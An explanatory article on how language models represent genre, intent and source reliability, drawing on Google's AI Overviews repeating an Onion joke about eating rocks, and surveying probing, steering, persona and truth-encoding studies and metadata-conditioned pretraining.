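# How language models represent genre, intent and evidential norms

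## Genre, intent and evidential norms, and how researchers look for them inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its training text includes news reports, satire, novels and scientific explanation, which differ greatly in how far they are meant to be believed. Researchers want to know whether a trained model distinguishes these kinds of text internally, and whether it also represents the writer's intent and the source's reliability. If it does, those internal signals might help make its answers more trustworthy.

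The sentence "Geologists recommend eating at least one small rock per day" is false wherever it is printed. On a satirical website it is a joke, and it deceives nobody who knows the site. In a newspaper it is an error that the editors have to correct. In a science explainer for schoolchildren it is arguably worse, because people go to explainers for settled knowledge. The three publications differ in how far they vouch for the sentence, and readers can't tell this from the sentence alone.

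The Onion, an American satirical publication, ran the sentence as a headline in 2021. In May 2024 Google's search engine presented it as advice. Google had just launched AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes above the search results, and users asked it how many rocks to eat. The Journal (2024), an Irish news site, reported that the summary credited geologists at UC Berkeley with the view that "you should eat at least one small rock per day" and suggested hiding rocks in ice cream and peanut butter. Many of the screenshots circulating at the time were fake, but this one was real. A Platformer journalist got the rock advice first-hand (*Google’s AI search setback*). The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* reported that the summaries also repeated as fact a 2005 Onion joke about the colour of the CIA's highlighters.

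The summary cited ResFrac, a geological software company that had reposted The Onion's article. According to the note on ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), the company did so because the geophysicist in The Onion's photograph was one of its advisers. So the joke reached Google's system from a site that looks like a sensible source on rocks. In *AI Overviews*, Google blamed a "data void". It said that almost nobody had asked the question before and almost no serious page answered it, so the search ranking supplied one of the few pages that did. Google then limited satire and humour in the summaries and built better detectors for nonsensical queries.

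This is weak evidence about the language model itself, because Google designed the summaries to show only what top web results support. The model may have had no internal trace of the joke, or it may have had one that made no difference because the system's task was to restate the page. The user sees advice to eat rocks in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell them apart.

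### Four properties of a text

*Genre* here means a recognised kind of text with its own purpose and conventions, such as satire, news report or scientific explanation. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) define it similarly in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, by the text's function, the author's purpose and the form.

*Register* is the way language varies with the situation of use, a phrase Gracheva (2023) takes from the linguists Douglas Biber and Susan Conrad. In medicine, for instance, the same fact can appear in textbook prose or in heavily abbreviated notes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) treats register as the vocabulary, syntax and density of abbreviations that the same content takes on for different audiences.

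*Communicative intent* is what the writer is trying to do with a sentence, such as inform, mock, entertain or deceive. *Evidential norms* are the standards a writer has to meet before asserting something in a given kind of text, such as naming a source or reporting data.

Particular genres, intents and evidential norms usually occur together, so people rarely distinguish them, but a text can easily combine them in other ways. Biber and Conrad observe in *Register, Genre, and Style* that trainee journalists learn the written conventions of news reports. Satirists learn the same conventions. The Onion's rock article attributes its claims to experts and closes with an "At press time" line about Americans in hospital after trying to eat boulders. It is satire written in the register of news, so it imitates the evidential norms of journalism without being obliged to meet them.

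Genre, intent, adherence to evidential norms and truth can vary separately. If a local reporter hears from a neighbour that a factory is closing and prints it in good faith without calling the factory, the genre is news and the intent is to inform, but the report falls short of the norms. It may still be true. A rival who invents the same closure to hurt the factory could publish an identical article, and only the intent would differ. In fiction, a novelist can correctly write that Krakatoa erupted in 1883, but is also free to move the eruption to 1890, and no reader could demand a correction.

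This complicates experiments. A classifier that separates Onion articles from Reuters articles may have picked up satirical intent, but it may equally have picked up absurd subject matter, The Onion's house style, or the Reuters dateline. A property that occurs together with the one under study and can be mistaken for it is a *confounder*, and texts contain many of them. Researchers also cause some confusion by using "genre" and "register" loosely. For example, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, take some of their genre labels from the Corpus of Online Registers of English.

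### The basic methods

Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. The model cuts a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, which every layer then updates. The numbers that the model computes along the way are its *activations*. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers per token at each. The running list at one token position is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

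h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where attention moves information between token positions and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the information at each position. The layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it. Something that an early layer writes can therefore persist for later layers to pick up, and the residual stream is a natural place to look for a signal such as "this text is a joke".

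The simplest tool is the *linear probe*, a classifier that a researcher trains on the activations while leaving the language model alone. To build one for satire, she runs the model on a set of labelled articles, saves the activation vector h for each, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

comes out near 1 for satire and near 0 for everything else. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1, so that a sum of 2 becomes 0.88 and a sum of −2 becomes 0.12. In geometric terms w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a text lies.

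The choice of tokens a probe reads matters because genre is a property of the whole text. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how well several probes detected high-stakes conversations in unfamiliar data. The three that used every token scored between 0.737 and 0.774, while the two that used only the last token scored about 0.69.

A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation vector x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary:

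x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction, which researchers call a *feature* or latent, and each f is its strength on the current input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths, which drives nearly all of them to zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three such networks on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

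People or another model label a feature afterwards, by looking at the texts that activate it. Templeton and colleagues then try to establish that the concept is present when the feature is active, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour to match. They had more trouble measuring whether the feature is active every time the concept appears. This matters for the satire features that researchers have since found, because a feature can be active only on satire and still miss much of it.

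The remaining tools intervene. In *activation patching* a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and position, and measures how much the output moves. She might give the model the rock claim once under The Onion's name and once under a newspaper's, which is roughly how the outlet-name experiments work. If copying one layer's activations carries the verdict across, that layer holds something the verdict depends on. *Steering* adds a chosen direction v to the activations while the model runs:

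h' = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Researchers often set v to the average activation on one kind of text minus the average on another, or to the probe's own w. *Amnesic probing* instead subtracts the part of h that lies along w, to see what the model can no longer do without it.

### Three claims that need different evidence

If a probe identifies satire from a model's activations with 95% accuracy, the property is *readable*, meaning that an outside classifier can predict it from the activations. This doesn't show that the model *uses* the property, which would mean that its own outputs depend on it. Nor does it show that the signal is *useful*, which would mean that acting on it makes the answers better.

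Probes and feature activity test only the first claim, while patching, erasure and steering test the second. Testing the third requires comparing the model's answers before and after the intervention, on a task that matters in practice. Steering causes the most confusion here because a large change in behaviour can look like success. A model steered to treat everything as satire would reject the weather forecast as well as the rock advice.

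### Why a high probe score proves little

Even the first claim is hard to establish, because a probe is itself trained, and a sufficiently flexible one can learn a task that the model never represented in any interesting way. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on representations from ELMo, an older language model, to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with random labels, so a probe can do well on them only by memorising words. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

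On the real task, a linear probe and a small neural network scored almost the same, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2% and the neural network 92.8%. Selectivity was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and only 4.5 for the neural network, so we can learn very little about ELMo from the neural network's near-perfect score. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0). These results are a good part of why researchers now prefer plain linear probes.

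Genre is a property of a passage, not of a word, so probes for genre need a different control. One option is to shuffle the labels among the texts. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues instead trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral-7B with random parameters. They argue that if the real model's activations give better results, the probes rest on true representations and not on spurious correlations. The gap does show that training added something the probes can use, but it doesn't rule out spurious correlations. A trained model also represents *topic* far better than a random one does, so if the explanations in a dataset are mostly about science and the stories mostly about people, a topic detector will look like a genre detector and pass this control.

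The remedy is to test on a *held-out topic*, one that the training texts lacked. Roussinov and Sharoff (2023), in *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, did this for genre on a large scale, though they trained classifiers on the text itself rather than probes on activations. They describe how a detector of FAQ pages can come to rely on the word "hurricane" because the FAQs in its training set happened to cover hurricanes. To measure the effect, they sorted texts by 25 topics and built pairs of training sets, equal in size and balance, one full of a given topic and one nearly free of it. When tested on that topic, classifiers trained on the second set scored 20 to 30 points lower than those trained on the first in F1, a score out of 100 that combines missed cases with false alarms.

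GPT-4o, a larger model, also lost accuracy when the topic changed. Roussinov and colleagues later gave it five examples in its prompt and asked it to tell two genres apart, a task on which guessing gets 50%. It scored 90.4% when the examples were on the same topic as the test texts and 68.8% when they were on other topics. A detailed instruction to ignore subject matter and attend to style and purpose raised the lower score only to 76.0%. Holding out the topic doesn't remove every confounder, because in both studies each genre came from its own source (the reviews from Amazon, the instructions from StackExchange), so a classifier could score well by recognising the website.

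Probes on activations show similar drops when the data change. The high-stakes probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* scored between 0.885 and 0.996 on familiar data, and each scored 0.20 to 0.28 lower on a different dataset. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes for students' language proficiency averaged 0.587 on an agreement scale, but 0.379 on new collections of essays, barely above the baseline. The essays' language and topics probably caused the drop. Barez and colleagues point out that a low score does not prove a property is absent, because the model may encode it in a form that the probe cannot capture.

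### From readable to used to useful

A signal that survives all this may still have no effect on the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions information left over from earlier processing that stays in the residual stream but that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a clear case in image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could extract the count from the parts of the image that held the objects, but patching those activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, the same positions did influence the answer, although a probe could barely extract the count there. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found a milder version when it tested four language models on relations between broader and narrower concepts. The relations were linearly readable in all four, but in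 Qwen3 14B the directions that carried them had only weak control over the model's word predictions.

Interventions also have limitations. Erasing a direction may change nothing because the model stores a second copy of the information elsewhere, and any change it does cause may come from damage to a neighbouring concept. A steering direction that works on one kind of input often fails on another.

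An example of the full sequence done well has to come from outside genre. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a linear probe to predict which tasks it favoured. The predictions correlated with the model's choices at 0.867, and at 0.834 on topics absent from the probe's training data. A comparison with a probe on a separate text-encoding model showed that task content didn't explain the whole result. They then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's. Varying the strength moved the share of choices for the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Even here, the preference was most readable at layer 32, where the probe generalised best, but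 most influential at layer 23, where steering worked best.

None of that shows better answers, and *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a case where a failure signal could be read from the model but steering did not improve its answers. Liu studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, which is statistically reliable but modest, since always guessing the more common class yields 66.7%. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from the failure on 1,273 questions, and none helped. Steering along a direction common to all the kinds of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Liu attributes these results to heavy overlap between the failure signal and the computation the model needs to answer at all.

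A signal can still be useful even if no one changes the activations. Liu also trained a probe to estimate whether a finished answer was correct, so that a system could withhold doubtful answers. On new questions, the probe scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one 61% of the time. That is only a little better than chance, which is 50%, but the probe beat all five standard uncertainty measures that Liu compared it with.

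## Theory and training experiments: why a text predictor might learn about its sources

Language models are ordinarily trained only to predict the next token, without labels showing which texts are satire or which newspapers check their facts. Writers are fairly consistent. If an author has got one fact right, the next is probably right too, and an author who has invented one expert may well invent another. A model can therefore predict a text better if it can infer what kind of writer produced it.

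### How much a guess about the writer is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all writers are reliable and half are not. The reliable ones write true sentences 90% of the time and the others 30% of the time. Before reading anything, we should expect a sentence to be true with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. If the first sentence turns out to be true, Bayes' rule gives the chance that its writer is reliable:

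P(reliable | true) = (0.5 × 0.9) / 0.60 = 0.75

The chance that the next sentence is true then rises to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3, which also happens to be 0.75. If the first sentence is false, the chance that the writer is reliable falls to 0.125, and the chance that the next sentence is true falls to 0.375.

Training rewards this kind of updating because it minimises the model's average *loss*, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the text that actually comes next. Loss can be measured in bits. A predictor that always gives the next sentence a 60% chance of being true has an average loss of 0.97 bits on that question. Taking the previous sentence into account lowers the loss to 0.87 bits, and knowing the type of writer outright would lower it to 0.68.

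The example takes for granted that the model can tell whether the first sentence is true. Often it can't, but reliable writers may also differ in ways that are easier to spot, such as naming their sources. The same arithmetic works for genre and intent, or for any other hidden property that affects what comes next. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, give a general version, which for a list of possible sources s comes to

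p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, s) · p(s | x)

Here x is the text so far and y is the continuation. The term p(s | x) is the probability that the text came from source s, and p(y | x, s) is the probability that this source would continue with y. The sum runs over all sources.

This shows only that training rewards learning about sources. A model could get much of the improvement in prediction from thousands of narrow patterns, such as predicting another Onion-style joke after the first one, without any general representation of reliability.

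### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) argued in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models do learn something more general. They wanted to explain why a model's activations seemed to distinguish true statements from false ones even though nobody had labelled its training data for truth.

According to the persona hypothesis, each source of text, such as the US health agency CDC or the conspiracy site InfoWars, is an *agent* with its own beliefs and style. Agents with features in common form a *persona*. The BBC and the New York Times, for example, share many beliefs and write in a similar formal style. No agent is right about everything, so to form a general notion of truth, the model must connect agents that are right about different subjects. The hypothesis is that the model infers a persona from the text so far, represents it in its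 activations and continues the text to match. This can work only if truthful agents have recognisable features in common.

Joshi and colleagues first tested whether the persona can be detected before the model answers. They gave Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. They trained a linear probe to predict, from the activations on the question alone, whether Alpaca's answer would be true. The probe did best at layer 17, with an F1 score of about 65%, modestly above chance. It also beat chance in five of the six largest topic categories, so it wasn't simply detecting subjects on which Alpaca was weak.

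I think this is weak evidence for personas of *sources*, because all the questions came from one benchmark. Joshi and colleagues themselves suggest that the probe picked up style or false presuppositions in the question.

Their fine-tuning experiment, which trained an existing model further on a small dataset, is stronger. They fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the other 164. The facts in one set don't help with the other. For example, learning that blood type doesn't influence personality doesn't help answer a question about weather and climate. Yet the share of truthful answers rose from 39.0% to 74.4% as rated by an automatic judge, and from 31.7% to 58.0% as rated by the researchers. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the automatic score to 9.8%.

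Practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. Alpaca scored 24.4% when fine-tuned on the same number of ordinary questions from TriviaQA, and 37.8% with questions from MS MARCO. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the TruthfulQA questions worked as well as fine-tuning on four fifths, as we would expect if the model already had a truthful persona and only had to switch to it.

Joshi and colleagues mention a more mundane explanation in a footnote. Many TruthfulQA questions contain a false presupposition, so "no" is often the right answer, and a model could improve by learning to contradict the question. They therefore tested the models on 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the score there only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margins of error, while fine-tuning on false answers had a much clearer effect, lowering it to 30.7%.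 So there is decent evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less truthful in general, but weaker evidence that it can make a model more truthful in general.

### Truthful and untruthful agents in an artificial world

The second half of the hypothesis concerns the training data. Nobody can test it by removing all the truthful sources from internet text, so Joshi and colleagues built a small artificial dataset of arithmetic equations. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one. If the true meaning of "op" is addition and the false one is subtraction, then 3 op 2 is 5 for an agent who uses the true meaning and 1 for an agent who uses the false one. Every equation begins with the name of the agent who wrote it.

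In one version of this world, two agents nearly always use the true meanings of all the operators and two nearly always use the false ones. In the other version, each agent is right about a different set of operators, so no group of agents is generally truthful. The researchers trained four-layer transformers from scratch on each version. They then trained probes to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested them on operators left out of the probes' training. The probes scored higher and more consistently when the world contained a truthful group.

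The model's answers showed the same dependence. The researchers added agents whose equations covered only three of the four operators, then asked the model what these agents would write with the fourth. In the world with a truthful group, the model gave true answers for a truthful agent and false answers for an untruthful one. In the other world, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new agent, because that agent most resembled one that was wrong about the fourth operator.

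Probes on the last layer could recover both the true and the false answer to an equation, whichever agent had written it. The model apparently computed both answers and then selected one. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness may only have to change which answer is selected. That would explain why so few examples were enough for Alpaca.

Real pretraining is harder in at least two ways. Web text doesn't begin with a token that identifies its author, so the model has to infer the agent from the writing. Real sources also don't divide neatly into truthful and untruthful. A newspaper may be careful about elections and careless about nutrition, which looks more like the artificial world without a truthful group. We would need evidence from real text, not just the arithmetic, to know how closely the internet resembles either version.

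### How a one-layer transformer can learn to separate true from false

Joshi and colleagues' explanation requires truthful writers to share some recognisable feature. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a model can learn to encode truth without any such cue, provided that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones. They call this the *truth co-occurrence hypothesis*.

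Their evidence that real text behaves this way is weak. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators coded the factuality of each event. Among the events with a definite code, 2.1% were coded as certainly false, and two events from the same article both had that code about twice as often as chance would predict. But the codes describe how the article presents the event. In "The factory did not close", the closure is coded as false even if the sentence is accurate, so the clustering of these codes doesn't show that errors cluster.

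In the theoretical part, each training example is a sequence of four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The model can therefore use the first pair to predict whether the second will be correct.

Suppose that a model has memorised all the correct pairs but ignores this clue. It gives the correct y′ a probability of about ρ and spreads the rest over the A possible attributes. When A is very large, its average loss on y′ is

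H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A, where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

A model that checks the first pair has no loss on true sequences and a loss of log A on random ones, which averages to (1 − ρ) log A. Checking therefore lowers the average loss by exactly H(ρ), which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Ravfogel and colleagues then worked out how a transformer with a single attention layer makes the check:

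1. Attention combines information from x and y at the later positions in the sequence.
2. The subject "capital of France" contributes a vote for "Paris" and subtracts its own code. The attribute "Paris" contributes the code for "capital of France" and subtracts a vote for "Paris".
3. If the pair is true, these contributions cancel. If the pair is "capital of France, Rome", they leave behind a vote for Paris, a negative vote for Rome and the codes of two different subjects. The resulting vector is longer.
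4. *Layer normalisation*, a standard transformer operation, rescales all vectors to the same length. It leaves the vote for the correct second attribute relatively large after a true pair and relatively small after a false one, so the model is confident in the first case and hedges in the second.

In symbols, with g(x) for the correct attribute of x, the contributions in steps 2 and 3 add up to

−α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

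where e stands for the code of a subject, u for a vote for an attribute, and the α and β for positive weights. When y = g(x), the two codes refer to the same subject and the two votes to the same attribute. They cancel completely if the weights match.

The rescaling also creates the truth direction that a linear probe finds. Every vector contains a fixed component that marks its position in the sequence. Say this component is 1, and the vector has length 1.4 after a true pair and 2 after a false pair. Rescaling the vector to length 1 changes the component to 0.71 after a true pair and 0.5 after a false one, so a probe can separate the two cases from that component alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate true from false at the first attribute.

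When all of the model's parameters were trained on data with 99% true sequences, it learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches, it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false first pair. The truth direction appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, and at roughly the same time the model became less confident in its memorised answer on false sequences. With 99.9% true sequences, the direction appeared later, and with 100% it never appeared.

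### Does the same thing happen in pretrained models?

Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B in a narrow setting, using simple sentences about which language a person speaks. A linear classifier on the model's activations separated true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy in the middle and late layers. As the hypothesis predicts, the model gave the correct language about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false sentences.

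They also examined Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies of the model during training. The probe's task here was to predict whether the preceding statements were true. Its score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
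| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Memorisation rises sharply first, and the truth signal rises more slowly, but the two phases overlap heavily. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that layer normalisation produced the signal in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. The small model shows that co-occurrence is enough to create a truth direction, but large models may well form theirs in another way.

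In the small model, "truth" means only the attribute that most often accompanies a subject in training. By that definition, a myth that enough people repeat on the web would count as true. The model also cannot distinguish kinds of falsehood, so a satirical article and a fraudulent one would both count simply as false, although a reader should respond to them very differently. For the same reason, it is unclear what a truth direction should do inside a novel. Later experiments on fiction and role-play examine this question.

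### Learning more from reliable sources

In the experiments so far, the source affects how a model continues a text. It could also affect how much the model learns from the text, so that a claim from an encyclopedia changes its later answers more than the same claim from an anonymous forum. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using sources that had no prior reputation.

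They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and wrote short definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", meaning that xyz is Cleopatra. The first string is a tag that stands for the source. It is random, so any difference in how the model treats two tags has to come from the fine-tuning, which had two stages:

- In Stage 1, the model saw definitions together with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers (xyz was a queen), and definitions with the other tag never did.
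- In Stage 2, the model saw only new definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one. There were no questions, so nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.

The researchers then asked about the new aliases. The model, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, answered better when the definition had carried the reliable tag, even though it had predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well during training. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning* because the model had learned which text to learn from, although no part of the training procedure was designed to teach this.

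The effect is small, but it held up over 20 runs, each with fresh aliases and tags. It also depended on how reliable the tag had been in Stage 1. A tag that was right only half the time made no difference. When the tags were 95% dependable, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one, even though it had seen questions and answers that contradicted the false ones.

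In one control, the researchers gave some Stage 2 definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on aliases defined with this new tag than on those defined with the reliable one, which they could not explain. This suggests to me that Stage 1 may have taught the model to discount the bad source more than to trust the good one.

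The effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters and grew with model size. On the direct questions, it appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits the known failure of models trained on "A is B" to learn "B is A".

### Why the tag might matter

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. One concerns *gradients*, the directions in which training adjusts the parameters. Stage 1 may make the gradient for a reliable definition point in much the same direction as the gradient for the matching answers, so that learning the definition also improves the answers. The researchers measured the angle between the two gradients, using definitions the model had not yet seen, and found closer alignment for the reliable tag. Larger batches should weaken this tendency, and they did weaken the effect, but they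 also lowered performance on everything else.

The other explanation is that the model stores definitions from the two sources in different places and learns to retrieve them from only one. If it did this by checking the tag when it answers, a probe should be able to read the tag from the activations when the model is asked about the alias. In the standard setup, linear probes couldn't detect the tag, or even whether the alias had ever had a definition. That makes an explicit check unlikely, though the model might still retrieve from one place without representing the tag.

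A source can influence what a model learns during training without leaving a label of its reliability that a probe can detect. So even if a probe finds no such label when the model answers a question, the source may still have affected the answer.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same result as an inference about the source. On this account, the model has seen what a source claims and what followed, and it infers that the source is reliable because that would explain why the two match. This description is helpful, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective required the model to apply its conclusion to new definitions.

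It is doubtful whether any of this happens with realistic documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that asserted a false fact, and varied who appeared to vouch for it. The level of belief was the same whether the documents used real people and institutions, fictional ones or none. Replacing technical language with lay language lowered belief on some tests. Consistency between the documents and direct repetition of the fact mattered more than who vouched for it or how technical the language was.

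The model could observe that the tags were always reliable, whereas the synthetic documents all agreed with one another and gave it no new reason to prefer one source. Still, if ordinary pretraining had given these models a strong general tendency to learn more from respectable institutions, it should have appeared in the experiment with synthetic documents. The models' sensitivity to technical language suggests that register may matter more than the name of the source.

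### Putting the web address before each document

A web page's address is a crude label for its source, but developers normally discard it before training. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict only the document, not the address. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out so that the model would also work without them. This "cooldown" was necessary because a model trained only with addresses averaged 50.3 on ten benchmark tasks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for a model trained the ordinary way.

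With the cooldown, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 after training on 160 billion tokens of text, a third fewer than the 240 billion an ordinary model needed to reach that score. The method also helped at other sizes from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, although the researchers had the resources for only one run of each.

Gao and colleagues also replaced each address with a random string, the same one for every document from that site, and the average was again 56.7. Short topic labels written by another model gave 56.6. The model only needed to know which pages belonged together, not which site they came from, so the result with real addresses does not show that it had learned which sites to trust.

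Even with the random strings as labels, a model could learn about reliability by discovering that pages under a certain string are dependable, just as Pythia did with tags. Gao and colleagues consider this possible, but they also think the labels might simply help the model organise its training text, without any notion of quality. Their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

Two further studies tested which labels help. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. A model given full web addresses performed as well after 60 billion tokens as an ordinarily trained model did after 100 billion. Educational quality scores and labels for topic and format didn't help. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the gain from the cooldown method, possibly because they used different data and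 tests.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, then found that the earlier labels had been too coarse. A quality score with three levels didn't speed up training, but the same score given to a tenth of a point sped it up about as much as the URL did. Replacing a fixed list of topics and formats with free-form descriptions also helped. The URL has an unfair advantage because its last part often summarizes the page, which reveals some of the words the model has to predict.

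In one variation, they put the label *after* the document, so that the model had to predict it from what it had read. With either detailed topic and format labels or the coarse quality score, the model needed only 80 billion tokens to reach the performance that otherwise took 100 billion. Learning to classify documents apparently helped the model learn from documents in general, though the benchmark average rose by only about half a point.

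### Steering with an address

A model trained with web addresses also responds to them in its prompt. Gao and colleagues put addresses before questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, without giving any worked examples. The model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of the anonymous forum 4chan and 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster. Across all ten tasks, invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com raised the average score from 56.7 to 57.2, while the score of a model trained without addresses barely changed. Prompting with Wikipedia's address also made freely generated text less toxic.

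The model may do better with Fact Monster than with 4chan because it recognises the quiz-like format of a trivia site, rather than because Fact Monster is more credible. Most of the gap comes from the improvement with Fact Monster, and very little from any harm done by 4chan. To isolate credibility, one would have to compare a good trivia site with a bad one.

For steering, the topic and format labels that had failed to speed up training turned out to be the most useful. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi computed the model's scores for the next token with and without a label and exaggerated the difference:

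guided score = score without label + γ (score with label − score without label)

At γ = 1 the label has its ordinary effect, and higher values amplify it. GPT-4o rated continuations of history prompts on a ten-point scale for qualities such as correctness and relevance. With γ = 1.5, the label for a knowledge article about history raised the average rating from 5.35 to 7.15, and Britannica's address raised it from 5.70 to 6.73. But part of the benefit requires no special training, since a model that had never trained with labels improved from 5.52 to 7.04 when the researchers guided it with the words "Quality Score: 5".

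The same control can make answers worse. When the researchers set γ to 4 and chose the label for a personal blog about fashion and beauty, the model roughly matched the genre but gave an absurd answer, writing that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry".

### Labels can weaken the ability to recognise a source

If a label always identifies a text's source, the model has less need to infer it. Higuchi and colleagues showed that this can hurt the model's performance. They generated text from 32 artificial grammars, built from five levels of rules with two options at each level. During training, half of the sequences began with labels that revealed the options chosen at some or all of the levels. In the test, the model continued prompts without labels, and the researchers counted how often the result was grammatical.

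| Levels revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| 1 | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
| 3 | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The models trained with detailed labels failed almost completely when given five tokens but caught up when given 25. Partial labels gave a modest advantage at 25 tokens. Average loss on unlabelled text, the usual measure of training progress, was nearly the same for all the models, so it would not have revealed the problem.

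After five tokens, probes could identify the grammar from the model trained without labels, but they were close to chance on the models trained with three or five levels revealed. The likely cause, in terms of the formula at the start of this section, is that labels make it easier to learn what each source would write, p(y | x, s), but leave the model worse at recognising the source, p(s | x). With a longer prompt, recognising the source is easy enough that this weakness no longer matters.

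The same pattern appears more weakly in real text. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found that training with web addresses raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.8 when the prompt contained five worked examples, but only from 46.7 to 46.9 when it contained none.

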